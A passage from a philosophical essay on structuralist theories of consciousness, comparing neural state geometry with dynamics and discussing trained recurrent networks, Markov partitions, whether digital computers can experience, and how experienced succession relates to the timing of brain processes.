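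A similar mismatch can appear within a single network over time. In representational drift, the activity patterns associated with a task gradually change. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) uses simulations with trained networks to illustrate how the low-dimensional dynamics that carry out the task can remain stable under such drift.

### Bending a ring and cutting it

In the flip-flop networks, differences in geometry arose during training. Ostrow and colleagues also changed the geometry directly while keeping the dynamics fixed. They used a ring attractor, a network that models how the brain tracks the direction of an animal's head. Its units form a ring, and a bump of activity marks the current direction. A constant input moved the bump around the ring at a steady speed, with some noise.

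After each simulation, they converted every unit's synaptic activation s into a firing rate

r = 1/(1 + exp(−βs)),

and raised β from 0.1 to 4. This function is smooth and reversible, so it relabels the states without altering the transitions. It can change distances a great deal. At β = 0.1, activations of 0, 1 and 2 give rates of 0.50, 0.525 and 0.55, which are evenly spaced. At β = 4 they give 0.50, 0.982 and 0.9997, so the first gap is about 27 times as large as the second.

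Raising β made the bump narrower and bent the ring out of its plane. Two dimensions captured 99 per cent of the variation at low β but only 30 per cent at high β. The DSA distance from the least deformed ring had a standard deviation of 0.0175 across all trials and values of β. The Procrustes distance varied, with a standard deviation of 0.13 across trials even at a single value of β. The DSA distance was never exactly zero, which Ostrow and colleagues attributed to approximation and numerical error.

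This deformation would matter to a structuralist about colour. A ring of eight units could represent eight hues, with the bump moving one place at each step. If the bump is broad enough for the states to lie on a flat circle of radius 1, the distance is 0.77 between neighbouring hues, 1.41 between hues a quarter of the way round from each other, and 2 between opposite hues. If only one unit is active at a time, every pair of hues is 1.41 apart. The two systems are conjugate because they run through the hues in the same order and at the same speed, but in the second, red is no more similar to its neighbours than to its opposite.

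The test also exposes a difficulty for theories based on geometry. The synaptic activations were identical at every value of β, and only the firing rates changed. A single run of a network therefore has two geometries, depending on whether the researcher measures activations or firing rates. A structuralist who says that distances between states determine similarity has to say which quantity defines the states, and has to justify that choice by more than its having the best fit to the reported similarities. The dynamical comparison avoids this problem because a smooth, reversible conversion between the two quantities preserves the transitions.

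Ostrow and colleagues then tested a change in the attractor itself. They removed units from one end of the ring's layout, which weakened the connections that close the ring. Let c be the number of units they removed and l the greatest distance over which two units can connect. The parameter

α = 1 − c/l

is 1 for an intact ring and falls to 0 when the gap is too wide for any connection to cross. For every value below 1 the attractor is, by their definition, a line. They compared each network with the fully cut one at α = 0. The DSA distance stayed close to zero for most values of α, then jumped almost to π/2, half of the maximum.

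The jump came at around α = 0.9, so some networks that count as lines scored like rings. Ostrow and colleagues expected an early jump because both the method and the data involve randomness. The wiring may also contribute, because at α = 0.9 the gap is only a tenth of the maximum connection length. Many connections still reach across it, so the bump can probably cross. If so, the score describes the network's behavior more accurately than the strict definition of a line does.

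A narrow cut that the bump cannot cross would be another case of similar geometry with different dynamics. Most distances in state space would barely change. But if the cut fell between red and purple, the state would have to travel through all the other hues to get from one to the other, even though the two would still be close together.

### How much trained networks vary

The flip-flop task seems to fix a network's dynamics and leave only its geometry to chance, but more recent work shows that this varies by task. *Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic* describes 90 networks that learned to add three numbers, each 0, 1 or 2, and indicate whether the sum was a multiple of 3. The numbers arrived as brief pulses at random times within one second. All the networks had 100 units and the same basic architecture, but they differed in activation function,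 time constant, noise level and random starting weights.

The networks arrived at qualitatively different mechanisms. Some settled into a steady oscillation, and each pulse shifted its phase (its position within the cycle) by an amount that depended on the number but hardly on when the pulse came. The phase at the end of the trial gave the remainder on division by 3. Others had no such oscillation. One had six clusters of end states arranged in a hexagon and moved around them like a clock, another stepped across a grid of attractors, and another moved along a line. Another network oscillated quickly and ended in nine clusters instead of three.

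DSA placed the phase-code network from the paper's main example in a region of its own, surrounded by a variety of other solutions. Inspecting individual networks gave stronger evidence, because the paper describes fitting each model from one time step to the next and does not mention using past values, and Ostrow and colleagues found that DSA can miss a shared oscillation without them. The paper also notes that its task is simple and that a harder version might allow fewer solutions.

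Even when ordinary training keeps producing one kind of dynamics, others may be possible. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a way to search for them. The researchers train one network on a task, then train a second with a penalty if a linear formula can predict its activity from the first network's. They repeat this with more networks, penalizing each for similarity to all the earlier ones.

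The penalty targets geometry, since a network whose states were a rotated or stretched copy of another's would be linearly predictable. The new networks had different geometries, but they also used different dynamics and encoded the task's variables more nonlinearly. On every task, they lacked the fixed-point attractors and slowly changing states of the usual solutions. Pushing the geometry far enough changed the dynamics as well, although a network could in principle avoid the penalty with a nonlinear relabelling of the same dynamics. Geometry and dynamics in the flip-flop networks may therefore be independent only within the range of solutions that ordinary training finds.

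There is no general account of when geometry and dynamics constrain each other. Pellegrino and Chadwick, in *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations*, describe the link between the two as poorly understood.

### What is lost without distances

Structuralists explain judgments of similarity by distance. Conjugacy does not preserve the order of distances, so a criterion that requires only conjugacy, or only the same attractors, cannot support that explanation.

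Suppose two flip-flop networks each store their eight memories at the corners of a box. The sides of the box all have length 1 in the first network, and have lengths 1, 1 and 3 in the second. Every pulse has the same effect in both networks, so their dynamics match. A memory that differs from the current one only in the third bit is at a distance of 1 in the first network and 3 in the second. A memory that differs in the first two bits is at a distance of 1.41 in both. If distance determines similarity, the memory that differs in the third bit is the more similar of the two in the first network but the less similar in the second. Comparing the dynamics of these transitions alone would not reveal this difference.

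A defender of a purely dynamical criterion can point out that judging similarity is itself something a system does. If a relabelling matches two whole systems, including the parts that take in the question and produce the answer, they will give the same judgments however their states are spaced. The flip-flop networks show how this can happen, because each has output weights fitted to its own geometry and all of them give the correct answers.

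On this reply, two systems with opposite orderings of distance make the same judgments, so distances between their states cannot determine those judgments in both. The theorist would need another basis for similarity, such as how the systems respond when asked to compare two things. The theorist would also have to reject Fleming and Shea's proposal that distances between patterns of neural activity account for experienced similarity.

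None of the networks in these experiments had to judge similarity, so it is still unknown whether systems that agree in their similarity judgments would also differ this much in geometry. Researchers could train networks with several architectures to make the same similarity judgments about colours, then compare their geometry and dynamics. If the geometries still varied as much as they do in the flip-flop task, structuralists would have less reason to treat distance as the basis of experienced similarity.

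With noise, distance has some effect on dynamics even without explicit judgments. Suppose the state settles at whichever corner of the box is nearest. A random push of 0.8 along a side of length 1 carries it past the midpoint, so the network loses a memory, while the same push along the side of length 3 does not. The networks then differ in which memories they are likely to confuse. Conjugacy between the noise-free rules does not capture this difference. Comparing the probabilities of noisy transitions could detect it and so recover part of the similarity structure from dynamics, provided that the noise does not stretch along with the states.

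## Theories that place experience in states and theories that place it in transitions

Theorists of consciousness disagree about what must match for two systems to have the same experiences. Some theories require a match in the similarity relations among states. Others treat a stretch of activity as the unit of experience and require a match in the changes that the systems can undergo. The two kinds of theory differ less than they seem to, because a criterion stated in terms of trajectories can still ignore the rule that determines how one state leads to the next.

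### Similarity relations among neural states

Quality-space theories arrange experiences by similarity, as in the colour cone. Neurophenomenal structuralism, which Lyre defends alone and with Fink and Kob, adds that relations among neural states should match the relations among experiences. Kleiner credits Fink, Kob and Lyre with turning this into a new way to search for the neural correlates of consciousness, the brain activity that goes with an experience. If people judge orange to lie between red and yellow, the researcher looks for brain activity in which the pattern for orange lies between the patterns for red and yellow. This could help rule out brain areas that become active only as a result of the experience. By this criterion, two people's reds are the same when they have corresponding places in corresponding structures.

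The criterion can include temporal relations. Kleiner explains that a mathematical structure is a set of points with relations or functions that connect them. "Comes directly after" is a relation, like "is more similar to", so a theorist could add it and require the map to preserve it. But a space built only from similarity judgments omits it, so the criterion gives the same result for A, B and C, the three systems that move between the corners of a square in different orders. Integrated information theory, which derives the structure of an experience from a state's causes and effects, even allows rich experience in a system where nothing changes.

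A theory that places experience in states can still allow an experience to depend on more than the present state. Fleming and Shea consider whether the whole structure of activation space affects what an experience is like. If it does, what seeing red is like depends partly on states the brain is not in at the time. They think this could be reconciled with theories that locate experience in sensory areas. It would be harder to reconcile with theories that require a further system to represent the full content of an experience, because that system would have to represent the whole structure again.

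Yoshimi (2011), in *Phenomenology and Connectionism*, links the two camps with a function that assigns a conscious state to each brain state. As the brain changes, the function gives the matching sequence of conscious states, so the dynamics of consciousness follow from those of the brain. But a conscious state may not determine which one comes next. Suppose brain states a and b both give an experience of red, and a leads to a brain state that gives orange while b leads to one that gives green. Each experience determines the next only if brain states that give the same experience always have successors that also give the same experience, which is the condition for a semi-conjugacy.

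### The space of all possible trajectories

Fekete and Edelman (2011), in *Towards a computational theory of experience*, hold that trajectories, rather than points in state space, realize experience. Fekete, van Leeuwen and Edelman (2016), in *System, Subsystem, Hive*, restate this view and call it geometric theory. They choose a duration, such as 100 milliseconds or one second, and consider the space of all trajectories of that length that the system could produce. Each point in this space is a whole stretch of activity.

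Fekete and colleagues think that even the simplest experience is relational, so their theory includes trajectories that the system never runs. An experience of red, for example, belongs to a category, which is a region in the space of hues and connects with many other categories. They therefore assume that the trajectory space is isomorphic to the space of experiences, meaning that the two have the same structure. Nearby trajectories then realize similar experiences, and clusters of trajectories correspond to categories.

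Edelman and Fekete (2013), in *I am what I am*, argue that experience is a process rather than a state. They hold that what a system experiences cannot depend on how an outsider interprets its activity. A dynamical system, they argue, interprets itself, in the sense that it computes its future from its past and its inputs, and this takes time. The argument gives a structuralist some reason to include the transition rule in the structure, but it does not establish that experience is a process. A momentary state could matter to a system because of what the rule would do next, and the experience could still belong to that state.

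Because the theory requires a system's distinctions to be independent of outside observers, it also requires gaps, meaning trajectories that the system cannot produce. Suppose a camera chip has a million light sensors that do not affect one another, and each can take any value between 0 and 1. Every sequence of values is possible, so the trajectories evenly fill a solid cube of very high dimension. An engineer can divide the cube into "faces" and "landscapes", but nothing in the chip's activity marks the boundary. Fekete and colleagues compare this to drawing with a single colour of ink, which produces a shape only if some of the page stays blank.

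Such gaps can separate clusters or form holes. A circle has a single one-dimensional hole, a hollow sphere has a single two-dimensional hole, and the surface of a ring doughnut has two one-dimensional holes and one two-dimensional hole. Fekete and colleagues propose counting the holes of each dimension at every scale.

In the square, for example, A and B visit the same four states, but their two-moment trajectories form different shapes when we join any two that are closer than some threshold. In A, any threshold between 1.41 (the distance for neighbouring starting corners) and 2 (the distance for opposite ones) joins the four trajectories into a ring with a hole in the middle. In B, the trajectories first form two separate pairs, then all join at once when the threshold passes 1.73, so no hole appears at any threshold.

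The hole counts also measure how rich a system's experience can be. The theory predicts that this structure disappears when consciousness does and becomes more elaborate as experience becomes richer. The theory treats richness as constant within one state of consciousness, such as full alertness.

### Cells that respect the dynamics

Dynamical emergence theory, which Moyal and colleagues developed from geometric theory, describes experience more coarsely. People cannot tell very similar shades apart, so the theory groups a system's states into macrostates, sets of states that count as one. An analyst could group states in endless ways, and most groupings would reflect the analyst's choices more than the system. The theory therefore requires the macrostates to be the cells of a Markov partition or a generating partition.

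A partition divides a state space into cells so that every state is in exactly one. Take an invented system whose state is a number between 0 and 1, with the rule

x → x + 0.5 if x < 0.5,  x → 2 − 2x if x ≥ 0.5.

Cutting the line at 0.5 gives two cells, L (left) and R (right). Apart from end points, the rule maps L onto R, and R onto both cells. L is therefore always followed by R, while R can be followed by either. Starting from 0.2, the system goes through 0.7, 0.6, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.9 before returning to 0.2, which gives the labels L, R, R, R, L, R.

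The partition is Markov because the rule spreads each cell over whole cells. The present label therefore determines which labels can come next, and earlier labels add nothing. If we cut the line at 0.6 instead, the partition is no longer Markov. A point in the new left cell can stay there for one step, as when 0.05 leads to 0.55, but the next step always takes it out, as when 0.55 leads to 0.9. The left label therefore never occurs three times in a row, and to know whether another left label can follow, we need the previous label as well as the present one.

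The partition at 0.5 is also generating, which means that the sequence of labels identifies the state. The label L places the starting state between 0 and 0.5. The labels L, R, R narrow this to between 0 and 0.25, and L, R, R, R, L narrow it to between 0.1875 and 0.25. The full sequence leaves only 0.2. (If a rule is reversible, the sequence also extends into the past.)

Atmanspacher and beim Graben (2007), in *Contextual Emergence of Mental States from Neurodynamics*, apply partitions of this kind to the mind. They classify mental states, such as wakefulness and sleep, and group all the neural states that go with each. They then ask whether the groups are stable under the brain's dynamics. A transition matrix records which groups can follow which, with a 1 for a possible transition and a 0 for an impossible one. For the cells L and R, the rows are (0, 1) and (1, 1). With suitably long time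 steps, wakefulness and sleep always alternate, so their rows are (0, 1) and (1, 0).

They expect a finer classification, based on what experiences are like, to behave differently. Any experience should be able to lead to any other in enough steps, as L and R can in two. A transition matrix with this property can come from a generating partition, but the simple alternation of waking and sleeping cannot, because no record of it, however long, reveals which neural states the brain passed through.

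Atmanspacher and beim Graben call the mental and neural descriptions topologically equivalent, meaning conjugate, when the partition is generating. In the invented system, this is true except at the boundary. The states 0.499 and 0.501 are almost the same but have different first labels, so the labelling is not continuous there. Likewise, two nearly identical shades of colour on either side of a boundary could get sequences that differ starting with the first label. A structuralist would have to recover their similarity from something other than the labels.

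Atmanspacher and beim Graben think psychological theories may be so hard to combine because the categories researchers choose for convenience are unlikely to form a generating partition. They also count instability under the dynamics as a strong argument against a familiar category of mental state. But generating partitions are hard to find, and researchers know them explicitly for very few systems. Nobody has shown that the brain has one whose cells correspond to experienced colours.

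### Experience as a path through macrostates

In dynamical emergence theory, an experience is the system's trajectory through its macrostates. Moyal and colleagues require the structure of experience to be isomorphic to that of the system's "macrostates and their transitions". They hold that this isomorphism is also sufficient for some degree of experience, provided the structure comes from the system itself and not from an outside interpretation.

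Moyal and colleagues think a waking brain may supply suitable macrostates because its activity tends to form coordinated patterns that last for a while and then change abruptly. *Dynamical emergence of phenomenal consciousness* (Moyal and Edelman, 2019) had already described experience in terms of such metastable macrostates, in which the system stays briefly without getting trapped. Under the theory, experience can occur before activity settles into an attractor. Moyal and colleagues object to theories that require it to settle first, because these do not explain why reaching an attractor should feel like anything.

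The full description of an experience has two parts. The first is a directed graph, in which each point is a macrostate and the arrows are transitions. Each point is labelled with how long the system stays in that state, so looking at a red dot for 500 milliseconds differs from looking at it for 600. The second part is a measure of similarity, which should give a tree of categories in which crimson is a kind of red and red is a kind of colour.

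Moyal and colleagues leave the measure of similarity open and suggest trying several, then keeping those that best reproduce people's similarity ratings and the smallest differences people notice. This is a sensible start, but if researchers choose a measure because it fits the ratings, they cannot also count those ratings as evidence for the theory. They would have to test the measure on new people or new stimuli.

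The theory also separates how much a system can experience from how much it is experiencing. Someone who looks from a blank wall to a crowded street has a richer experience without becoming more alert. Geometric theory does not allow for this difference, because it ties richness to the state of consciousness. Moyal and colleagues still measure capacity by the complexity of the whole trajectory space, but they measure the amount of experience at a given time by the complexity of the single trajectory. They propose testing both measures on brain recordings at different levels of arousal, with plain fields of colour and with complex scenes, but report no such test.

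### Two criteria of sameness

According to Moyal and colleagues, geometric theory counts two systems as having the same experiences if their trajectory spaces are topologically equivalent, meaning that one can be stretched or bent into the other without tearing or gluing. They say this claim needs empirical testing, and their own theory requires isomorphic macrostates instead. Under their theory, a biological and an artificial group of neurons could have identical experiences if they had the same transition function.

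Topological equivalence of trajectory spaces is a weak condition. Suppose a system follows a continuous rule and receives no input or noise. Each starting state then determines one trajectory, and the match between starting states and trajectories is one-to-one and continuous in both directions, whatever the rule is. The trajectory space therefore has the same topology as the set of possible starting states, so a static comparison of those states would find the same holes.

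Bounded input does not change this if the input can push the next state anywhere within a fixed distance of where the rule alone would send it. Subtracting the rule's contribution from each step turns the trajectory space into the set of starting states combined with the set of possible pushes, which again has the same topology for every rule. The rule can still affect which starting states count, for example if the analyst includes only states on an attractor. The rule also matters if the available inputs depend on the state. But two systems can have topologically equivalent trajectory spaces and move through their states in quite different ways.

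Fekete and colleagues' hole counts keep more information because they depend on distances at every scale. If every corner of the square counts as a macrostate and trajectories last two moments, the systems on the square show how much the verdict depends on the version of each theory.

| What must match | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Distances among states (quality spaces) | Yes | Yes |
| Topology of the trajectory space (geometric theory) | Yes | Yes |
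| Holes and clusters at every scale (geometric theory) | No | Yes |
| Graph of transitions (dynamical emergence theory) | Yes | No |
| Graph and distances under one map (dynamical emergence theory) | No | No |

The topological version gives the same result as the static test because each system has only four separate trajectories. The scale-sensitive version does not detect the difference between A and C, and neither does any other comparison of distances between segments. The graph of transitions detects that difference but does not distinguish A from B.

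If two systems have Markov partitions that are also generating and share the same graph, they allow the same sequences of labels, and each sequence picks out one state in each system. Their rules are therefore conjugate, setting aside boundary states. Neither conjugacy nor the graph depends on distances, so the two networks that stored eight memories at the corners of differently shaped boxes would have the same graph. Dynamical emergence theory can distinguish these networks only by its measure of similarity.

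### Telling red from green

Topology alone cannot distinguish red from green. Suppose the trajectories for pure hues form a ring. Turning the ring so that every trajectory for red takes the place of one for green preserves its topology. If the hues are unevenly spaced, we can stretch some parts of the ring and squeeze others as we turn it, which also preserves the topology. Kleiner's test requires that the only structure-preserving map be the one that leaves everything in place. The topology of a ring fails this test because many other maps preserve it too.

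Geometric theory needs distances because it uses them to explain similarity. A theorist who explains the likeness of red and orange by the distance between trajectories cannot consistently treat two systems as the same when their distances differ. The best repair is to require the distances between trajectories to match, at least in rank order. Hole counts are not enough for this, since they give the number of holes at each scale but not the positions of the trajectories.

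Colour also raises a problem for the claim that a solid space contains no distinctions. The colour cone is solid, with grey in the middle and no gap between pale and vivid shades. If the trajectory space for colour has the same structure, it has no holes either. Fekete and colleagues could reply that their claim is about an evenly filled solid, and that trajectories may crowd around some colours and thin out between them. But distances can account for much of the difference between shades without any crowding. An irregular solid has no symmetries, so every point has a unique set of distances to the others, which satisfies Kleiner's condition. Gaps matter more for explaining why colours fall into categories than how one shade differs from another.

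Transitions alone do no better than topology. A screen can show any colour after any other, so at a coarse enough timescale every colour macrostate has an arrow to every other. We could then exchange red and green, or shuffle all the colours, without changing the graph. Recording how often each transition occurs might break the symmetry, but the frequencies would depend partly on what the person happened to look at. At a finer timescale, activity might have to pass through orange to get from red to yellow, and the graph would then contain some of the similarity structure. Neither theory settles whether this happens, which is an empirical question.

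### Who chooses the grain and the duration

Under both theories, an outsider cannot decide what a system experiences, so it is a problem that the analyst chooses the duration and grain. The choice of duration can change whether A and B count as sharing a structure, since both form a ring with a hole when trajectories last one moment, but only A does when they last two. Fekete and colleagues avoid choosing a single duration by allowing several at once, but a structuralist would then have to say whether two systems must match at all of them.

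The holes also depend on which trajectories count as possible. If a system swings back and forth with a fixed amplitude of 1, its trajectories form a loop around an empty middle. If it could also swing with any smaller amplitude, those trajectories would fill the hole, even though the rule governing its motion had not changed. Fekete and colleagues therefore restrict the space to starting states and inputs that can occur under normal conditions, and warn that ignoring these limits could make the results meaningless. But deciding what is normal for a brain takes judgment. They give the example of the brain stem, which researchers cannot switch off without catastrophe, so it is hard to tell whether it contributes to experience or only keeps the rest of the brain working.

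A Markov partition depends less on the analyst because the rule determines which cuts qualify, but more than one cut can qualify. In the invented system, cutting R again at 0.75 gives another Markov partition. L now leads to either half of R, the lower half leads to itself or the upper half, and the upper half always leads to L. The new graph has three points instead of two. If one analyst used two cells for the system and another used three for an exact copy, their graphs would not match.

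Moyal and colleagues accept that descriptions at several levels can all be valid for the same system. They could therefore compare every Markov partition of one system with every Markov partition of the other, and exact copies would match at each level. But in their theory, macrostates also correspond to experiences that people can tell apart, and the dynamics of the invented system allow ever finer partitions without determining which one to use. If we stop at the smallest differences people can notice, the grain comes from their reports. Atmanspacher and beim Graben face less difficulty because they never claim that neural dynamics are sufficient. On their view, the context, including the choice of mental categories, supplies something that the neural description lacks.

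Edelman and Fekete list three choices about the limits of the system that also need justification: the level (spikes, slower changes in voltage, or something smaller), the boundary between the system and the world, and the decision not to count the system's parts as separate subjects. They suggest that some levels can be ruled out. Processes inside atomic nuclei make no difference to how electrons behave in a solid, and similarly should make no difference to experience. This still leaves every level from the atom upwards. They came to think that the questions about boundaries and parts don't need sharp answers, and that picking out one largest system was arbitrary.

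Fekete and colleagues later tried to find an answer in the trajectory space itself. They proposed that a set of elements forms a real whole if, however we divide it in two, the whole has a different structure from its parts. Two unconnected networks, each with a ring of states, have one one-dimensional hole apiece. Their joint states form the surface of a doughnut, which also has a two-dimensional hole, so comparing the whole with the sum of the parts' holes would wrongly suggest that the two networks form a whole. They also offer a version that avoids this mistake by comparing the whole with the two parts running side by side, but they admit that they cannot yet give a concrete example of a system that provably has the required property.

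### Whether digital computers lack states of their own

Moyal and colleagues conclude that familiar digital computers cannot have experiences, because engineers decide which voltages stand for which symbols. The computer's representational states therefore depend on a convention and do not belong to the machine itself. Fekete and Edelman had earlier reached a similar conclusion by analysing a digital computer that simulates a network of neurons. They argued that the formal match between computer and network is only partial, and that only analogue systems that change continuously and remain open to their surroundings could be conscious.

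The argument from convention rests on a confusion between states and their names. A memory cell in a computer has two stable voltages, high and low, and moves towards one of them after a small disturbance. These voltages are attractors, whatever anyone calls them. Suppose a circuit gives a high output only when both of its inputs are high. The circuit computes "and" if high means 1, and "or" if high means 0. That choice is a convention, but the pattern of voltages is the same either way. Dynamical emergence theory compares systems by isomorphism, which does not depend on names, so the convention makes no difference by the theory's own criterion.

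The theory's defenders also claim that the right pattern of macrostate transitions is sufficient for some experience. To exclude computers, they would have to show that the voltages in a working computer don't form such a pattern. Saying that the circuits are digital is not enough, because voltages change continuously between stable values, and computers respond to outside input. If continuity matters, it must be continuity in the activity that realizes the experience, and that needs a separate argument.

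The narrower claim that a digital simulation of a brain need not share the brain's geometry still holds. Suppose the simulation stores a neuron's firing rate in four memory cells, with voltages of 0 or 1. The number 7 is 0111, 8 is 1000 and 15 is 1111. In the neuron, a rate of 7 is closer to 8 than to 15, but in the computer, 7 and 8 differ in all four cells, a Euclidean distance of 2, while 7 and 15 differ in one cell, a distance of 1. If distances between physical states determine how similar two experiences are, the simulation lacks the structure it simulates. This supports Fekete and Edelman's view that the match is partial, but the result depends on how the machine stores numbers. A different code could bring neighbouring numbers closer together.

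The simulation could still reproduce the network's transitions, step for step, at the precision of its arithmetic. Whether it matches the network under dynamical emergence theory therefore depends on the measure of similarity, which Moyal and colleagues leave open. A measure based on voltages would separate the two systems, while one based on which numbers lead to which could put 7 next to 8 again and treat the systems as alike.

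## Whether experienced change requires a matching change in the system

People experience change as well as qualities such as red and orange, which gives structuralists a reason to compare trajectories and not just states. The argument has four steps.

1. Two systems have the same experience only if their experiences have the same structure.
2. The structure of experience includes succession, change and duration.
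3. The temporal structure of the underlying process carries these features. One event seems to come before another because one stage of the process comes before another.
4. So two systems with the same experience must share the temporal structure of their processes.

Anyone who accepts structuralism about experience accepts step 1. If the two systems have matching states, step 4 requires those states to occur in the same order and last equally long, so the systems share a timed trajectory. Most of the dispute is about step 3, which we can call the mirroring premise.

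### Succession as part of an experience

William James denied in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) that experience comes in separate pieces. When thunder breaks a silence, he wrote, we hear thunder breaking in on silence and contrasting with it. The same clap would sound different if it continued earlier thunder, so what came before is part of what the clap is like.

Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology (the study of experience as people live through it), used the example of a melody in his 1905 lectures. If each tone vanished from consciousness when it stopped, we would hear only single tones. If each tone stayed as it was, we would hear a chord. Husserl concluded that a tone that has just ended remains in consciousness, but as something past. Two melodies can use the same tones in different orders, so a structure that contains only the tones and their similarities leaves out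 the order we hear them in.

Thomas Reid was one opponent of step 2. He held that the senses and consciousness are confined to the present moment, and that nobody could observe motion without memory. But even if memory contributes, watching a ball fly past differs from seeing it in one place and recalling that it was somewhere else. A structuralist has to account for that difference, whatever its source.

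James and Husserl support step 2, but neither supports the mirroring premise. James wrote that "a succession of feelings, in and of itself, is not a feeling of succession". Someone who heard the note C, forgot it completely, and then heard E would have successive feelings without a feeling of succession. Husserl likewise denied that the idea of succession comes from the fact that a mental act takes time. Phillips quotes both remarks in *The Temporal Structure of Experience* (2014) and adds that James, before rejecting the view, admitted an almost instinctive attraction to it.

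### A test for transitions

Whether the transitions between experiences belong to their structure is a further question. Kleiner and Ludwig (2024) point out in *What is a mathematical structure of conscious experience?* that a set of colours can carry any number of mathematical relations, including incompatible ones. A relation may therefore help to describe experiences without being a structure of experience. Kleiner and Ludwig count it as one only if something in the experience corresponds to it.

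They call any quality of an experience an aspect. A variation changes one experience into another and specifies which aspects replace which. A relation belongs to experience if it holds between aspects and some further aspect changes in exactly those variations that fail to preserve the relation. In their example, a person sees three colour chips and experiences the left one as less similar to a reference chip than the right one is. This experience of lesser similarity is the further aspect. Swapping the colours of the left and right chips removes it, while replacing both colours with others that stand in the same relation leaves it in place. The relation "less similar to the reference than" therefore belongs to experience.

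Heard succession also passes the test, provided that a single experience can present both tones. If we change C followed by E into E followed by C, the experience loses the aspect of C coming first. If we raise both tones by the same amount, the first still sounds earlier than the second. The condition matters because Kleiner and Ludwig treat an experience as something a subject has at a given time, and philosophers disagree about how much succession such an experience can contain.

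Transitions between whole experiences do worse on this test. Suppose a system's transition rule always takes it from experiencing red to experiencing orange, so that red "leads to" orange. The system now sees a red patch beside an orange one. If we change the orange patch to blue, the "leads to" relation no longer holds between the two colours it sees. To pass the test, the relation would have to correspond to some aspect of the side-by-side experience, other than the colours' similarity, that disappears when the relation does. Nothing about seeing red beside orange seems to correspond to the fact that red leads to orange.

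So the structure of experience includes the succession a person experiences, but not automatically the rule that determines which experience follows another. A theorist who wants to infer the system's transitions from experienced succession needs the mirroring premise or a replacement for it.

### The time represented and the time of representing

Dennett and Kinsbourne (1992), in *Time and the observer*, reject the mirroring premise by distinguishing vehicle from content. Before the telegraph, news could reach distant parts of the British Empire in the wrong order. In their example, diplomats in Belgium sign a peace treaty on day 1, and armies that have not heard of it fight at New Orleans on day 15. A commander in Calcutta learns of the battle on day 35 and of the treaty on day 40, but he can tell that the treaty came first because the letters are dated. The day a letter arrives is a property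 of the vehicle, while the date written on it is part of the content. The phrase "B after A" likewise mentions B first but represents A as earlier.

Dennett and Kinsbourne argue that events in the brain have definite times, but that those times do not determine the order in which things seem to happen. The brain does not timestamp its signals, so they suggest that it compares the contents of several signals and settles on the best fit, much as a film editor slides a soundtrack back and forth until it matches the pictures. An editor can also finish scene three before starting scene two, and the audience still sees them in the right order.

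Their main example is colour phi, an illusion that Kolers and von Grünau reported in 1976. A red spot flashes, and 200 milliseconds later a green spot flashes a short distance away. People report seeing one spot move across and change abruptly from red to green about halfway. The brain cannot have produced the green half of this movement before light from the green spot reached the eye. It therefore registered the two ends first and supplied the middle afterwards, but people experience the middle as coming between them.

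A defender of mirroring can respond in two ways. One is to say that the brain delays experience until it has assembled the whole sequence, then runs through it in the right order. Dennett and Kinsbourne call this account Stalinesque, after the show trials that staged a false story from the start. The other is to say that the person experiences two stationary spots, and a false memory of movement replaces that experience within a fraction of a second. They call this account Orwellian, after the rewriting of history in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

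Reaction times cannot decide between the accounts. Dennett and Kinsbourne expect that people who had to press a button on seeing red would respond about equally fast whether or not a green spot followed. That would seem to rule out a delay of 200 milliseconds, but a defender of the delay can say that the person pressed the button before becoming conscious of the red spot. Both accounts fit everything the person says, does and remembers, and Dennett and Kinsbourne conclude that the difference between them is only verbal. On their Multiple Drafts model, the brain keeps revising many contents in parallel, and no single version is the true stream of consciousness.

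If they are right, then over a few hundred milliseconds there is no single timed sequence of experiences for a trajectory to mirror. That conclusion is controversial, because someone could hold that one of the accounts is true even though no evidence could show which. The weaker claim, that a vehicle's order need not match the order it represents, holds either way. It shows that representing time does not require mirroring, though the brain may still use it.

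Dennett and Kinsbourne grant that the timing of signals matters at the beginning of perception. In a film, a spot moving left and a spot moving right may differ only in the order of two frames. The visual system has to preserve that order until a circuit detects the direction of motion, which in rabbits already happens in the retina. The result, "left to right", can then travel anywhere in the brain, early or late. This would explain Efron's 1973 finding that people could easily distinguish pairs of sounds, flashes or vibrations that differed only in their order, even when the interval was too short for them to say which came first.

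A structuralist who compares static geometry can use this result. If "moving left" and "moving right" are two activity patterns, they are two points in state space, just as red and green are. Klincewicz, in *Time, Unity, and Conscious Experience*, proposes temporal qualities, which are mental properties present whenever we detect a change in our surroundings. A quality space with such properties among its dimensions would include experienced change without any transitions.

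All the evidence so far concerns short intervals. When a traffic light turns from amber to red over several seconds, nobody doubts that a person watching it sees amber first. Over such intervals, the order of states may be a good guide to the order of experiences, even if it fails over milliseconds, the scale at which researchers usually compare neural trajectories.

### A momentary state or a stretch of time

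The mirroring premise is easier to defend if experiences themselves extend through time. On the retentional model, however, an episode of consciousness presents a stretch of time but has no significant duration itself, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Consciousness*. The episode combines a momentary phase of immediate experience with representations, or retentions, of the recent past. Someone who hears the last tone of C–D–E would hear E as present, D as just past and C as slightly further back, all at once. The idea comes from Husserl's account of melody.

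On the extensional model, the experience of hearing C followed by E has parts, and the part in which one hears C comes before the part in which one hears E. The philosopher Barry Dainton estimates that such an experience lasts about half a second. The two models differ over whether anyone aware of a succession must be aware of it at a single moment. Phillips, following Miller, calls this requirement the principle of simultaneous awareness. In *Perceiving Temporal Properties*, Phillips argues that the principle is false and creates most of the puzzles about how we can perceive change at all.

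Rejecting the principle does not by itself answer James. If a half-second experience is just a series of shorter ones, it is still only a succession of feelings. Phillips therefore holds that the whole stretch of experience is more fundamental than its parts. When a cricketer watches a ball travel the length of the pitch, he experiences its motion at each instant because that instant falls within the longer experience, not because he has a separate experience of motion at that instant.

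### Lee and Phillips on mirroring

Phillips defends what he calls the naive view, that the temporal structure of experience matches the apparent temporal structure of what is experienced. He applies it to order, simultaneity and relative duration. His main evidence is introspection. If we see a traffic light turn from amber to red, we can easily say which experience came first. If someone knocks twice, we can say whether hearing the first knock took longer than hearing the second. We reject similar questions about other qualities, such as which of two visual experiences was itself redder.

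In *Temporal Experience and the Temporal Structure of Experience*, Lee (2014) grants that mirroring seems plausible when we introspect, but argues that it conflicts with empirical facts about how the brain represents time. He thinks temporal experiences are atoms with no temporal structure of their own, though they need not be instantaneous. The brain might take a tenth of a second to produce an experience of C followed by E without any stage of the process corresponding to C alone. In *Consciousness and the Passage of Time*, Lee describes his account as similar in some ways to Husserl's.

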